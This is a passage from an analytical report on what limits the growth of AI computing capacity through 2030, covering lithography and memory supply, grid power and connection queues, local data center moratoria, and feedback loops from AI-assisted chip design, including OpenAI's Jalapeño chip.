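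The 1.3-fold growth in wafers depends on ASML. Its machines last for years, so the number in use grows more slowly than shipments do. Suppose chipmakers had 260 EUV machines at the end of 2025, about six years of shipments at that year's rate. If both increases go ahead, ASML would ship another 260 from 2026 to 2028, doubling the total at a growth rate of 26% a year. A new model due in early 2027 processes 260 wafers an hour instead of 230, and ASML sells upgrades for older machines, so 30% annual growth in wafers seems attainable.

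Memory makers also need ASML's lithography machines. They already account for 46% of ASML's equipment revenue, and the company expects its equipment sales to them to rise about 75% in 2026. A rush to relieve the memory shortage therefore leaves fewer machines for making processors, and lithography could become the bottleneck for both.

### An earlier forecast

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) estimated how large a single training run could be by the end of the decade, given constraints from power, chips, data and communication delays. It assumed that chip production would grow 30% to 100% a year, and identified packaging and HBM as the main constraints on that growth. After setting aside chips for inference and for rival developers, it estimated that one training run could use about 100 million H100e (range 20 million to 400 million).

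The forecast looks accurate so far, and if anything cautious. CoWoS capacity grew about 87% during 2025, and Micron's estimate of the HBM market rose 94%, from $18 billion to $35 billion, both near the top of the study's range. Packaging and HBM were the tightest stages that year, as forecast. By the end of 2025, buyers worldwide had bought 20 million H100e, the low end of the study's range for one training run.

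If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will reach about 860 million H100e at the end of 2029, and one run at the study's central estimate would use only 12% of it. If sales stay at the 33 million H100e projected for 2026, the stock will reach about 150 million, and the same run would need two-thirds of it. The central estimate therefore requires sales to keep growing, though not necessarily as fast as today.

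### Do suppliers hold back?

Some of the shortage may come from deliberate caution. Chipmakers risk years of idle fabs if they build too much, and a shortage lets them charge more for everything they sell. TSMC's Wei said the company discounts customers' forecasts because, even if each is honest, "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC also checks how far its customers' data centers have progressed, to make sure its chips won't sit in storage. In October it raised its sales forecast but left its 2026 capital spending at $60–64 billion, about 35% of the year's expected revenue.

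Memory makers have more reason to be careful because their industry has a history of gluts. They are also returning a lot of money to shareholders. SK Hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won ($75 billion) for 2026, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). SK Hynix says demand for its HBM is twice what it can deliver. Micron, which spent 21% of its revenue on capex in fiscal 2026, has promised to return all its excess cash over time.

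Manufacturers may return cash to shareholders even when they aren't holding back investment, because extra money can't immediately produce cleanrooms or EUV machines. Long-term contracts are also now moving some of the risk to customers. Memory makers are locking in up to 70% of their capacity for three to five years, according to *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026).

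Micron has signed 26 agreements, some lasting until 2031, that oblige customers to pay whether or not they take the memory. The contracted revenue is about $150 billion, and customers have backed it with $32 billion of financial commitments, mostly cash deposits, according to Rooprai (2026), in *Micron's AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells*. These commitments exceed Micron's capital spending for fiscal 2026. Large customers have reportedly also offered to pay for new production lines and EUV machines at SK Hynix.

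The contracts appear to be leading suppliers to invest more and build sooner. Micron said the contracts gave it the confidence to raise its capex. It expects to spend about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 and more in the second half, compared with $27 billion in all of fiscal 2026. ASML's customers have also told it that long-term commitments are leading them to build sooner. Goldman Sachs expects TSMC's capex to reach $85 billion in 2027, and UBS expects $90 billion.

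None of this can add much supply before late 2028, because fabs take so long to build. Until then, output depends mostly on decisions that chipmakers made before they had these guarantees. The guarantees are also incomplete. Micron's customers have put up about a fifth of the contracted amount, so in a severe bust Micron would have to collect the rest from companies that no longer needed the memory.

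## Limits in electricity, construction and local consent

AI chips need a building to house them and electricity to run them. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts (GW), close to New York State's peak demand of 31 GW. One gigawatt is enough for around a million US homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

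### From chips to gigawatts

To get 30 GW, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips of each type by the chip's rated power, roughly the most it can draw continuously. It then multiplies by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. The documentation for Epoch AI's sales database gives this multiplier as roughly two, which would lower the total to 24 GW.

Both totals include chips not yet installed. If 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, they needed about 18 to 24 GW at the higher multiplier. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives a similar figure of 21 GW for 2025.

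Power demand grows more slowly than compute because newer chips do more operations per watt:

growth in power for new chips = growth in new capacity ÷ growth in operations per watt

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that energy efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year. If new capacity doubles every nine months, it grows about 2.5-fold a year, so the power needed for each year's new chips grows about 1.8-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.4). If new capacity doubles every seven months, the power needed grows about 2.4-fold a year.

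Chip spending would have to grow at nearly the same rates as power capacity, because price-performance has improved about as fast as energy efficiency. A dollar of chips therefore needs about as many watts as it did a year earlier. Even if chip spending stopped growing, the world would still have to add roughly the same number of gigawatts every year.

The next table starts from the chips sold in 2025, which account for about 18 of the 30 GW. They supplied two-thirds of the compute but needed less power per H100e than older chips. The table assumes that nobody retires any chips.

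| Year | Power added, 9-month doubling | Total | Power added, 7-month doubling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 GW | 30 GW | 18 GW | 30 GW |
| 2026 | 32 GW | 62 GW | 42 GW | 72 GW |
| 2027 | 56 GW | 118 GW | 98 GW | 170 GW |
| 2028 | 100 GW | 220 GW | 230 GW | 400 GW |
| 2029 | 180 GW | 400 GW | 540 GW | 950 GW |
| 2030 | 320 GW | 720 GW | 1,300 GW | 2,200 GW |

A nine-month doubling time would require about 190 GW more power at the end of 2028 than at the end of 2025, and about 690 GW more at the end of 2030. A seven-month doubling time would require about 370 GW more at the end of 2028 and 2,200 GW more at the end of 2030.

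These figures may be somewhat high. Goldman Sachs expects companies to deploy 20 GW of AI data centers in 2026, compared with 32 GW in the table. The table's figure would fall to about 22 GW if the overhead were twofold and chips took three months to install.

Published forecasts for 2030 are much lower. ITU cites research by RAND, a policy institute, that AI data centers may need up to 327 GW worldwide, less than half the nine-month total in the table. RAND's figure is lower partly because it starts from 21 GW instead of 30, and partly because it grows about 1.7-fold a year instead of 1.9-fold.

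In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) projects 100 GW for US data centers in 2030 if current trends continue, but also finds that power needs have been doubling every year. These two statements are hard to reconcile. If the US share of the world's AI power matches its 58% share of AI investment, the US started 2026 with about 17 GW. Doubling every year would take it past 100 GW in mid-2028.

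### How much the grid can add

China connected 429 GW of generating capacity to its grid in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to an analyst quoted by the Delaware Valley Journal. Wind and solar made up 83% of China's increase. They produce far less than their rated power on average, so these figures overstate how many data centers the new plants could run.

On the nine-month path, the US would need about 58 GW for new AI chips in 2028, more than all the generating capacity it added in 2024. By the end of 2028, its AI data centers would need about 127 GW in total, slightly more than the average of 120 GW that the whole US industrial sector used in 2025.

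The nine-month path looks feasible worldwide through 2028, because the 100 GW it would need is less than a quarter of what China alone connected in 2024. The seven-month path would need 1,300 GW in 2030, nearly three times what China and the US together added in 2024. Even if factories could make the chips, grid operators would have to expand grids far faster than they ever have.

### Why connections take years

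Builders can put up a data center faster than they can get power to it. Epoch AI finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years. The median wait for a new US power plant to connect to the grid rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that transformers, which convert grid power to the voltage a site uses, now take four to five years to arrive, up from two to two and a half years before the AI boom.

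The connection process causes much of the delay. The grid operator simulates how a new plant or data center would affect power flows at peak demand. If any lines would overload, the operator works out what upgrades they need and what the applicant has to pay. The applicant then decides whether to go ahead.

Joining the queue costs little, and operators handle requests in the order they arrive. Developers therefore apply before they have customers, and sometimes in several places for a single project. Applicants have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000. Each withdrawal can force the operator to redo its studies of later projects, because those studies assumed the withdrawn project would pay for certain upgrades.

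The size of a connection queue can be misleading, as it is in Texas. ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, had more than 474 GW of connection requests in August 2026, about 90% of it from data centers (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). The grid's record peak demand is 91 GW. In September, ERCOT put 66.4 GW in its top tier and 127.9 GW in a second tier, and excluded 302.2 GW from its first group study, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

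Announced data centers are also poor evidence of future capacity. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects developers to build half of the proposed sites above 100 megawatts (MW), and half of those sites to reach their planned power. It therefore expects data centers to use about 25% of the planned power.

Even projects close to completion run late. NYU DRI reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of data center capacity planned for 2026 faces delays or cancellation, and attributes this to shortages of power equipment. A one-year delay to 6 GW would affect more than a quarter of the roughly 22 GW the world needs to install this year. The skilled workforce also grows slowly because a US electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years.

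### Getting round the queue

The quickest alternative to grid power is to generate electricity on site, usually with natural gas. When xAI opened its Memphis data center in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so it installed 422 MW of gas turbines. Ostrovsky reports that xAI brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days this way.

Other developers have followed, and the largest sites proposed in the first half of 2026 would run entirely off the grid, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026). But on-site power is usually more expensive and less reliable than the grid, and it can pollute the surrounding area. Nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in Memphis neighborhoods near xAI's turbines. Gas turbines, transformers and transmission lines are also in short supply, according to Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air*.

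Data centers could also use the grid's spare capacity by cutting their consumption at peak times. Utilities build for a few hours of extreme demand, so much of their equipment sits idle for the rest of the year. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the US grid could supply another 76 GW if data centers cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, equal to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. That would cover about two-thirds of the roughly 110 GW the US would need to add by the end of 2028 on the nine-month path.

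On-site batteries could keep the chips running through some of those peaks, although most batteries last only a few hours. Operators could also pause training runs or send users' requests to data centers in other regions. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* points out that large consumers currently have no established way to earn money by cutting demand when power is scarce. Without payment or a faster grid connection in return, owners have little reason to leave expensive chips idle.

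Some developers are looking abroad. North America's share of the power proposed for giant data centers fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026, while the share of Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14% to 21%. One of the largest foreign projects, OpenAI's site in the United Arab Emirates, could reach 2 million H100e by the start of 2028, according to Epoch AI.

### Can buyers pay their way out?

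Ostrovsky expects US power supply to keep up because electricity costs little compared with hardware, so companies that can afford the chips can also pay more for power.

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, for example, should cost well over $40 billion and draw 1.2 GW at its peak. Spread over five years, $40 billion is $8 billion a year. Running at full power all year, the campus would use 10.5 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $840 million at 8 cents each, half the average US household rate. If the price of electricity doubled, the total yearly cost would rise by only about 10%. Paying that premium makes sense if it gets the site running even a few months earlier.

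But a high bid can't always buy immediate delivery. The Information reported in 2025 that the Texas grid could supply only eight of up to 20 buildings at Abilene without new transmission lines, which would take several years to build. Transformers were so hard to get that OpenAI almost considered assembling its own. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* therefore argues that policymakers should focus on "speed-to-power", or how quickly a site can get electricity for its chips.

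High prices can finance turbines, batteries and sites in places with spare power, so electricity probably won't stop AI growth at a fixed number of gigawatts. But over one or two years, high prices add less supply, and AI companies mostly outbid other customers for what already exists. In 2025, electricity suppliers on PJM, the largest US grid, paid $14.7 billion at auction to secure enough generating capacity, up from $2.2 billion the year before. Costs like these can end up on household bills and turn local voters against data centers.

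### The largest single data center

The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, when xAI launched its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis. According to Epoch AI, it rose from about 80,000 H100 equivalents to 760,000 by May 2026. The trend is uncertain because it rests on only ten record-setting observations. When Epoch AI randomly varied the data to allow for errors, most of the fitted growth rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

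The record for power has doubled more slowly, about every 10 months. Compute grew 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, so compute per watt rose about 43% a year, which supports the 40% efficiency gain used above.

In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to take the record in July with 1.1 million H100e, and did not expect a much larger site until late 2027. It expected two sites with about 3.5 million H100e or more to bring the record back to its trend around the start of 2028.

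Newer data on power suggest a slower pace. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Amazon's New Carlisle campus for Anthropic as the largest site in November, at 1,037 MW, counting only the computing equipment. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. On those plans, the power capacity of the largest site would take about 16 months to double.

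The boom since 2024 has been faster than the longer trend. Epoch AI's 2025 study of more than 500 AI supercomputers found that the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019, while their cost and power needs doubled each year, according to a summary quoted by Human Progress. The study projected that the largest system in 2030 would need 9 GW. Doubling every year from New Carlisle's present size would reach 9 GW in early 2030, but the plans for 2028 are slightly behind that pace.

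The size of a single site matters mainly for training. Chips training one model must repeatedly combine their parameter updates, and slow links between distant sites can leave them idle. Developers can reduce these delays with fiber-optic cables and methods that exchange data less often. Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW training run spread across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart.

Inference is much easier to spread across sites. A single 72-chip rack can hold a trillion-parameter model and serve its users without exchanging data with other racks. With chips sold in 2025, a 25 MW site could power about 100 such racks. A hundred sites of that size could serve roughly as many users as one 2.5 GW campus, although they would cost more to build and staff. A pause in the growth of the largest single site is therefore weak evidence of how fast inference capacity is growing.

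### Local consent

US voters have begun to restrict where companies can build data centers. In November 2026, they favored new limits in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across 10 states, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) lists electricity bills, water use and air pollution among the main complaints.

The evidence on electricity bills is mixed. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 study which found that states with faster growth in electricity demand tended to have lower average retail prices, because utilities could spread the fixed costs of the grid over more sales. But more recently, data centers accounted for up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states.

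The local measures themselves probably affect little planned capacity. Slade, Stockton and colleagues count 265,967 votes across the measures, or roughly 6,000 each, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, so most of these places are small. Many of the limits apply only to data centers above 25 MW or only for a set period, such as 180 days, and state law often protects approved projects. A few measures go much further. One in Kansas places a 10-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

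State restrictions could matter far more. In July, New York stopped issuing permits for new data centers of 50 MW or more for up to a year. Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026) reports that more than 12 GW of large projects, including data centers, were waiting to connect to the state's grid. But AP's *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026) notes that New York has not attracted the largest sites so far.

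Texas matters more because so many companies want to build there. In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers seeking grid connections, and ERCOT paused approvals to switch on sites of 75 MW or more. That pause still appeared to be in effect in late November. ERCOT plans to finish the audit by December 10, but Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on data centers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

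If data centers make up 90% of ERCOT's top tier, as they do of the whole queue, the Texas pause affects about 60 GW of relatively serious plans. Up to 12 GW more is affected in New York. The combined total of up to about 72 GW is slightly more than the roughly 65 GW the US would add from 2026 to 2028 if it received 58% of the deployments Goldman Sachs forecasts.

Most of these projects will probably be delayed or moved rather than cancelled. According to Jacobs in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*, the Texas pause doesn't apply to sites that supply their own power or lie outside ERCOT's territory. The exemption gives developers another reason to install gas turbines, which may provoke new opposition from neighbors.

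Slade and colleagues, writing for an advocacy outlet, estimate that newly elected governors who support moratoriums threaten 41% of US data centers awaiting construction. In a deliberately severe case, the governors would block all of that capacity for a year and nobody would replace it elsewhere. Because the US receives 58% of AI investment, the world would then add about 24% less compute that year. At 2.5-fold annual growth, that would delay new capacity by about three and a half months. A longer slowdown would require restrictions to keep spreading faster than developers could find other sites.

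## Automating chip research and design

Better chips ease the limits set by money, manufacturing and electricity, because they do more computing per dollar, wafer and watt. Their price-performance now rises by roughly 30–45% a year, and people still do most of the research behind that. If AI did the research instead, chips might improve faster, and the better chips could run more AI researchers.

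### Three feedback loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe three loops in which AI improves something that in turn improves AI. They wrote their paper, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, for Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, and call it a rough research note.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
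|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research on algorithms, data and training methods | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to bring new technology into fabs and make the chips | 65% | 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | All the labor of building and running chip factories, using robots | Years to build new fabs | 80% | 5 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth |

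The delays and the last column come from Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, then chip research, then chip production. Software research needs only computers, and AI labs can generate their own training data for it. Chip research is also mostly mental work, but its tasks are more varied, and many of the experts work outside the AI labs. Chip production needs capable robots as well.

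The software loop lets existing chips do more work but doesn't make any new ones, so unlike the other two loops, it doesn't directly affect the doubling time of AI compute.

All three percentages assume that AI can already do the relevant work and that regulation or conflict doesn't get in the way. The chance that AI research will make chips improve faster by any given year is therefore lower.

### One pass around the chip technology loop

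In the chip technology loop, AI researchers design a better chip or manufacturing method, and existing fabs use it to make better chips. Those chips then run more AI researchers, or train more capable ones, which work on the next improvement. The loop doesn't need more fabs.

OpenAI designed its first AI chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom and with a lot of help from its own models. Engineers started writing the design code in February 2025, sent the finished design to the factory (tape-out) that November, and had working chips in May 2026, about 15 months after they started, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

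| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Design a chip, from first code to tape-out | 9 months for Jalapeño, usually 18 to 24 |
| Make the first chips | 6 months for Jalapeño |
| Make enough chips to match the computing power of the existing stock | About 12 months |
| Train a new AI model on them | About 3 months |
| Develop a new manufacturing process and bring it to high volume | More than 5 years |

The nine-month figure excludes early planning. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) counts about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out, which is still very fast for a new chip.

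The first four steps add up to 30 months at Jalapeño's pace, and AI greatly shortened only the first. Halving the design time meant the first chip came 15 months after the first code, instead of 24–30. Even if AI could design a chip instantly, the factory would still need about six months to make the first ones and many more months to produce them in large numbers. Companies can release new designs more often than every 30 months by overlapping generations, as OpenAI does, but the AI that works on each design has to run on existing chips.

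Forethought estimates 12 months, but the actual time depends on how fast sales are growing. In 2025 buyers added twice as much compute as existed at the start of the year, so new chips matched the old stock in a little over six months. If sales stayed at the 33 million H100e projected for 2026, matching a stock of 53 million would take about 19 months, or half that if the new chips were twice as good.

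New manufacturing methods take much longer to reach production than new chip designs. Forethought notes that fabs can often start making a new design without delay, whereas an improvement to ASML's machines has no effect until ASML builds the new machines and fabs install them.

### When a loop speeds up

A feedback loop can speed up, run at a steady pace or fizzle out. Davidson and colleagues' test is how many times chip performance per dollar doubles when the total research done so far doubles. They call this number *r*:

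performance per dollar ∝ (total research to date)^*r*

If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates. Suppose AI companies spend a fixed amount on computers for chip research, so the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to performance per dollar. Doubling the total research a second time takes twice as much work as the first time. If *r* is 1, there are twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes just as long. If *r* is 2, there are four times as many, so it takes half as long.

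The next table gives the effect on chips themselves, ignoring manufacturing delays.

| *r* | Time for each doubling of performance per dollar, compared with the one before |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times as long |
| 1 | The same |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long |
| 4 | 0.59 times as long |

If performance per dollar is growing 45% a year, it doubles about every 22 months. If AI researchers started at that pace and *r* were 4, the second doubling would take 13 months, the third eight and the fourth less than five. The fourth would be shorter than the time Jalapeño's first chips spent in manufacturing, so delays would start to limit progress after only a few doublings. The loop could still accelerate after that if each generation of chips were a bigger improvement than the last, but progress would be slower than the formula predicts.

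### What the history of chip research implies

The best-known evidence on *r* comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017). They divided the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers by the wages of skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could hire. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, the pattern known as Moore's law.

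An 18-fold increase is 4.2 doublings. Forty years of Moore's law is 20 doublings, or about a million-fold, which gives:

*r* ≈ 20 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 4.8

Using all 43 years gives 21.5 doublings and an *r* of 5.2. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of how quickly returns diminish implies an *r* of 5. Depending on how it is counted, the industry's research grew between 8-fold and 26-fold, so *r* could be from 4.6 to 7.2. These figures use annual research, while Davidson and colleagues' test uses the cumulative total, but the two grow at the same rate when research grows steadily.

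Some summaries turn five doublings, a 32-fold increase, into "five times". 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* cites the million-fold increase and then reports that doubling investment in chips has led to a fivefold increase in computing power. The fivefold figure comes from a later version of the paper, which also measures the productivity of the semiconductor industry. By that measure *r* is 2.5, and 2 to the power of 2.5 is about 5.6.

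Neither measure is ideal. Bloom and colleagues assume that transistor counts grew at a steady rate instead of measuring them year by year, and a transistor count isn't the same as performance per dollar. But Davidson and colleagues also get an *r* of about 5 from an earlier Davidson report that used performance per dollar. Present trends are also consistent with that figure. If chip research has kept growing about 6.8% a year, as it did until 2014, then price-performance growth of 30–45% a year implies an *r* between 3.9 and 5.5. If research has grown faster during the AI boom, *r* is lower.

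This is compatible with the paper's main finding that ideas are getting harder to find. Keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so the industry had to double its research only about every ten years. Over ten years, chips improved about 32-fold. If the researchers had been AI models running on those chips, the same computer budget would have paid for 32 times as many of them after ten years, and only twice as many would have been needed.

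Davidson and colleagues make several adjustments to the historical figure before applying it to AI. The first column below shows their steps, and the second repeats them from the lower starting point of 2.5.

| Adjustment | Starting from 5 | Starting from 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Count only mental work, assumed to be 60% of research inputs | 3 | 1.5 |
| Double it, because better chips also train more capable AI | 6 | 3 |
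| Reduce it by a third, because researchers have already made the easiest improvements | 4 | 2 |
| The same without the doubling for more capable AI | 2 | 1 |

They then lower the estimate by an unstated amount, in deference to experts who think today's chips are approaching physical limits. They still expect *r* to be well above 1, and give the loop a 65% chance of accelerating by itself. Combining this loop with the software loop raises the chance to 75%, because the two loops' *r* values add.

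Based on the table, *r* is probably above 1, but this is less certain than an estimate of 4 implies. With the lower starting point and no bonus for more capable AI, *r* falls to exactly 1. The 60% adjustment could also be too generous, because it assumes extra thinking can partly make up for a lack of experiments.

Any acceleration would eventually end. Forethought estimates that chips could improve about 100-fold within today's technology, and about a million-fold if they approached Landauer's limit, the least energy an ordinary computer must use to erase one bit. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in theory go further.

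### How much faster chips would have to improve

If new capacity keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow 3.3-fold a year. The next table shows how much faster price-performance would have to improve to make that possible, relative to three estimates of its current growth. "Twice as fast" here means each doubling takes half as long.

| Goal | If it now grows 45% a year | If 37% | If 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
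| 7-month doubling, flat spending | 3.2 times as fast | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| 7-month doubling, spending up 70% a year | 1.8 times as fast | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 9-month doubling, flat spending | 2.5 times as fast | 2.9 | 3.5 |

If spending stayed flat, the available improvements would also run out quickly. Chips alone would have to provide the 3.3-fold annual growth, so they would have to improve 100-fold in under four years and a million-fold in under 12. After four years, the industry would need a different kind of chip.

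The amount of extra research looks more manageable. In Bloom and colleagues' model, the rate at which chips improve is proportional to current research effort, so improving 1.8 times as fast takes 1.8 times the effort. If mental work is 60% of the effort and the number of experiments stays the same, researchers would have to do about 2.6 times as much mental work. Improving 3.2 times as fast would take about seven times as much mental work.

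Those numbers are probably too low for a sudden increase, because researchers would duplicate some of one another's work. Bloom and colleagues test a case in which doubling the number of researchers produces only 1.7 times as many new ideas, which would raise the required increases to about 3.6-fold and 13-fold.

The amount of thinking that goes into chip research would then have to keep growing about 25% a year in the first case and 50% in the second, to make up for ideas getting harder to find. AI compute is growing about 150% a year, so if AI could do the work of chip researchers, companies would have more than enough compute to run it. Experiments and manufacturing delays would then limit progress.

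### What AI does in chip design now

Chip design consists largely of writing and revising code. Engineers use a language such as Verilog to describe what the chip should do, and software converts the description into logic gates. Other programs arrange the gates on the silicon and connect them. Engineers then check that signals arrive on time and that the chip behaves as intended. At each stage they run a tool, study the results, change something and try again.

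The first AI tools for chip design handled single steps. Google's AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning to arrange the blocks of circuitry on a chip. Google DeepMind said in 2024 that Google had used it in designing the previous three generations of TPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*. By then, customers of Synopsys and Cadence, two of the largest makers of design software, had completed hundreds of chip designs with AI tools. In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, which rewrites code repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. It found a way to simplify an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU.

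Jalapeño is the strongest example so far of a finished chip that AI helped design throughout. OpenAI's models searched for better versions of the chip's circuits, and OpenAI compared the results with human designs.

| Circuit | Improvement over the human design |
|---|---|
| 16-bit multiplier | 56% |
| 4-bit dot-product block | 21% |
| 32-bit accumulator | 10% |
| Matrix unit | 10% less area |
| Vector unit | 8% less area |

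The largest gains were in small components, so the effect on the whole chip was smaller. If matrix units filled half of a processor, for example, making them 10% smaller would free 5% of its area. That equals less than two months of ordinary progress in price-performance.

The team that designed OpenAI's Jalapeño chip averaged fewer than 100 people, according to Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026). AI also helped after the first chips came back from the factory. In one test, it rewrote the software that computes attention and, in about 40 hours, raised performance from 0.31% to 88.94% of the chip's theoretical limit. Work like this shortens the wait between receiving a new chip and using it.

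But AI wasn't the only reason the project moved quickly. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said the team avoided difficult new technologies such as stacking processors in layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*. Broadcom also did much of the physical design. The first version left room for improvement, since a revised version reportedly delivers up to 25% more performance per watt.

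OpenAI reports that Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as the systems OpenAI compared it with. Shan and colleagues ran their own benchmarks on several leading open models and found that Jalapeño beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test. Nobody has measured how much of that advantage comes from using AI to design the chip and how much from designing it only for inference.

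Part of the advantage also wouldn't appear in Epoch AI's growth figures. Based on rated 8-bit speed, Jalapeño counts as about 1.7 H100e at 700 watts, and a GB300 counts as 2.5 at 1,400 watts. By that measure, Jalapeño provides only about 36% more compute per watt than the GB300.

Design companies without their own AI lab report smaller savings. Synopsys is testing agents in more than 50 customer projects. The agents plan a series of design tasks and run Synopsys's tools to carry them out. One customer, Fujitsu, reports a productivity gain of 10–30% in writing design code, according to ETN's *AI-agentti vie suunnittelun RTL-tasolta valmiiksi piiriksi*. Downing (2026) notes in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that the new agents from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens all depend on the companies' older tools.

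In September 2026 OpenAI and Synopsys agreed to build a model specialized in chip design, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*. A start-up called Architect Labs has already gone further on a small scale. Two people wrote the specification for its Redwood chip, and AI then wrote and checked the design in under two weeks. But Redwood hasn't been manufactured, and the design runs on a reprogrammable chip instead. The claim that it would deliver 3.4 times the performance per watt of a small Nvidia computer is a projection.

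### Experiments, know-how and fab delays

Most of these results are in design, the part of the loop that Nvidia and other chip designers handle. There is much less evidence that AI can take over research at TSMC or ASML, where the objections to the loop apply most strongly.

The main difficulty is that manufacturing research depends on physical experiments. An AI model can check a circuit in simulation within hours, but a new manufacturing method has to be tested on real wafers. If AI did a thousand times as much thinking with the same number of test wafers, it would spend most of its time waiting for results. It could choose experiments more carefully and replace some with simulations, but nobody knows how much this would help.

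Much of the knowledge is also unwritten. Forethought points out that chip specialists often pass it on from master to apprentice, so AI developers have little text to train on. Design companies have begun to address this problem. Nvidia trains models on its own design code and documents, and OpenAI's agreement with Synopsys gives it access to specialist tools and expertise. TSMC and ASML could train models on their own records too, but their engineers' practical skill with machines and materials will be harder to capture than code.

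Fab delays are a problem even if AI solves the research. Forethought replies that AI will automate the quickest parts of the work first, and the resulting progress will shorten the slower parts. It also argues that the slowest research, such as basic materials science, contributes little to the improvement in chips.

TSMC's plans offer a rough test of that reply. Its next major process should improve chips by about 12% a year, which is about 30% of the total improvement if price-performance grows 45% a year. Most improvement therefore comes from other sources, as Forethought's argument requires. But if the manufacturing process kept improving at only 12% a year, those other sources would have to speed up more. With spending growing 70% a year, a seven-month doubling would need them to advance 2.1 times as fast as now, instead of the 1.8 times needed if the manufacturing process sped up equally.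 With flat spending, they would have to advance 4.2 times as fast.

The historical estimates of *r* already include falling returns. Chips improved by five doublings for each doubling of research even though ideas were getting harder to find. Falling returns are therefore a valid objection only if they start falling faster than before. That could happen, because using fewer bits for each number, a recent source of faster chips, can add little more speed, and today's technology leaves room for only about two more orders of magnitude of improvement.

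Faster design also may not lead to more frequent upgrades. Ho doubts that OpenAI will complete one nine-month project after another, because the underlying technology won't be ready and a chip that is only 2% better wouldn't justify replacing a fleet.

Even fully automating chip design would take time to affect the supply of compute. If AI took over all chip design at the start of 2027 and worked at Jalapeño's pace, the first resulting chips would arrive in spring 2028. They would match the existing stock in about spring 2029. Improvements that needed a new manufacturing process would come in the 2030s, unless AI also shortened the five years such a process takes.

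## Robots that build chip factories

Better designs get more compute from each wafer, but the number of wafers depends on fabs. People still build the fabs, the machines inside them and the power plants that supply them. In the chip production loop, robots take over that work. Forethought includes every step in this loop, from mining and transporting raw materials to building and running the factories. The robots also make more robots, and the extra chips run the AI that controls the robots.

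### Doubling the workers as well as the factories

Economists often describe production with a formula like this one, where capital means machines and buildings:

output = technology × labor^0.7 × capital^0.3

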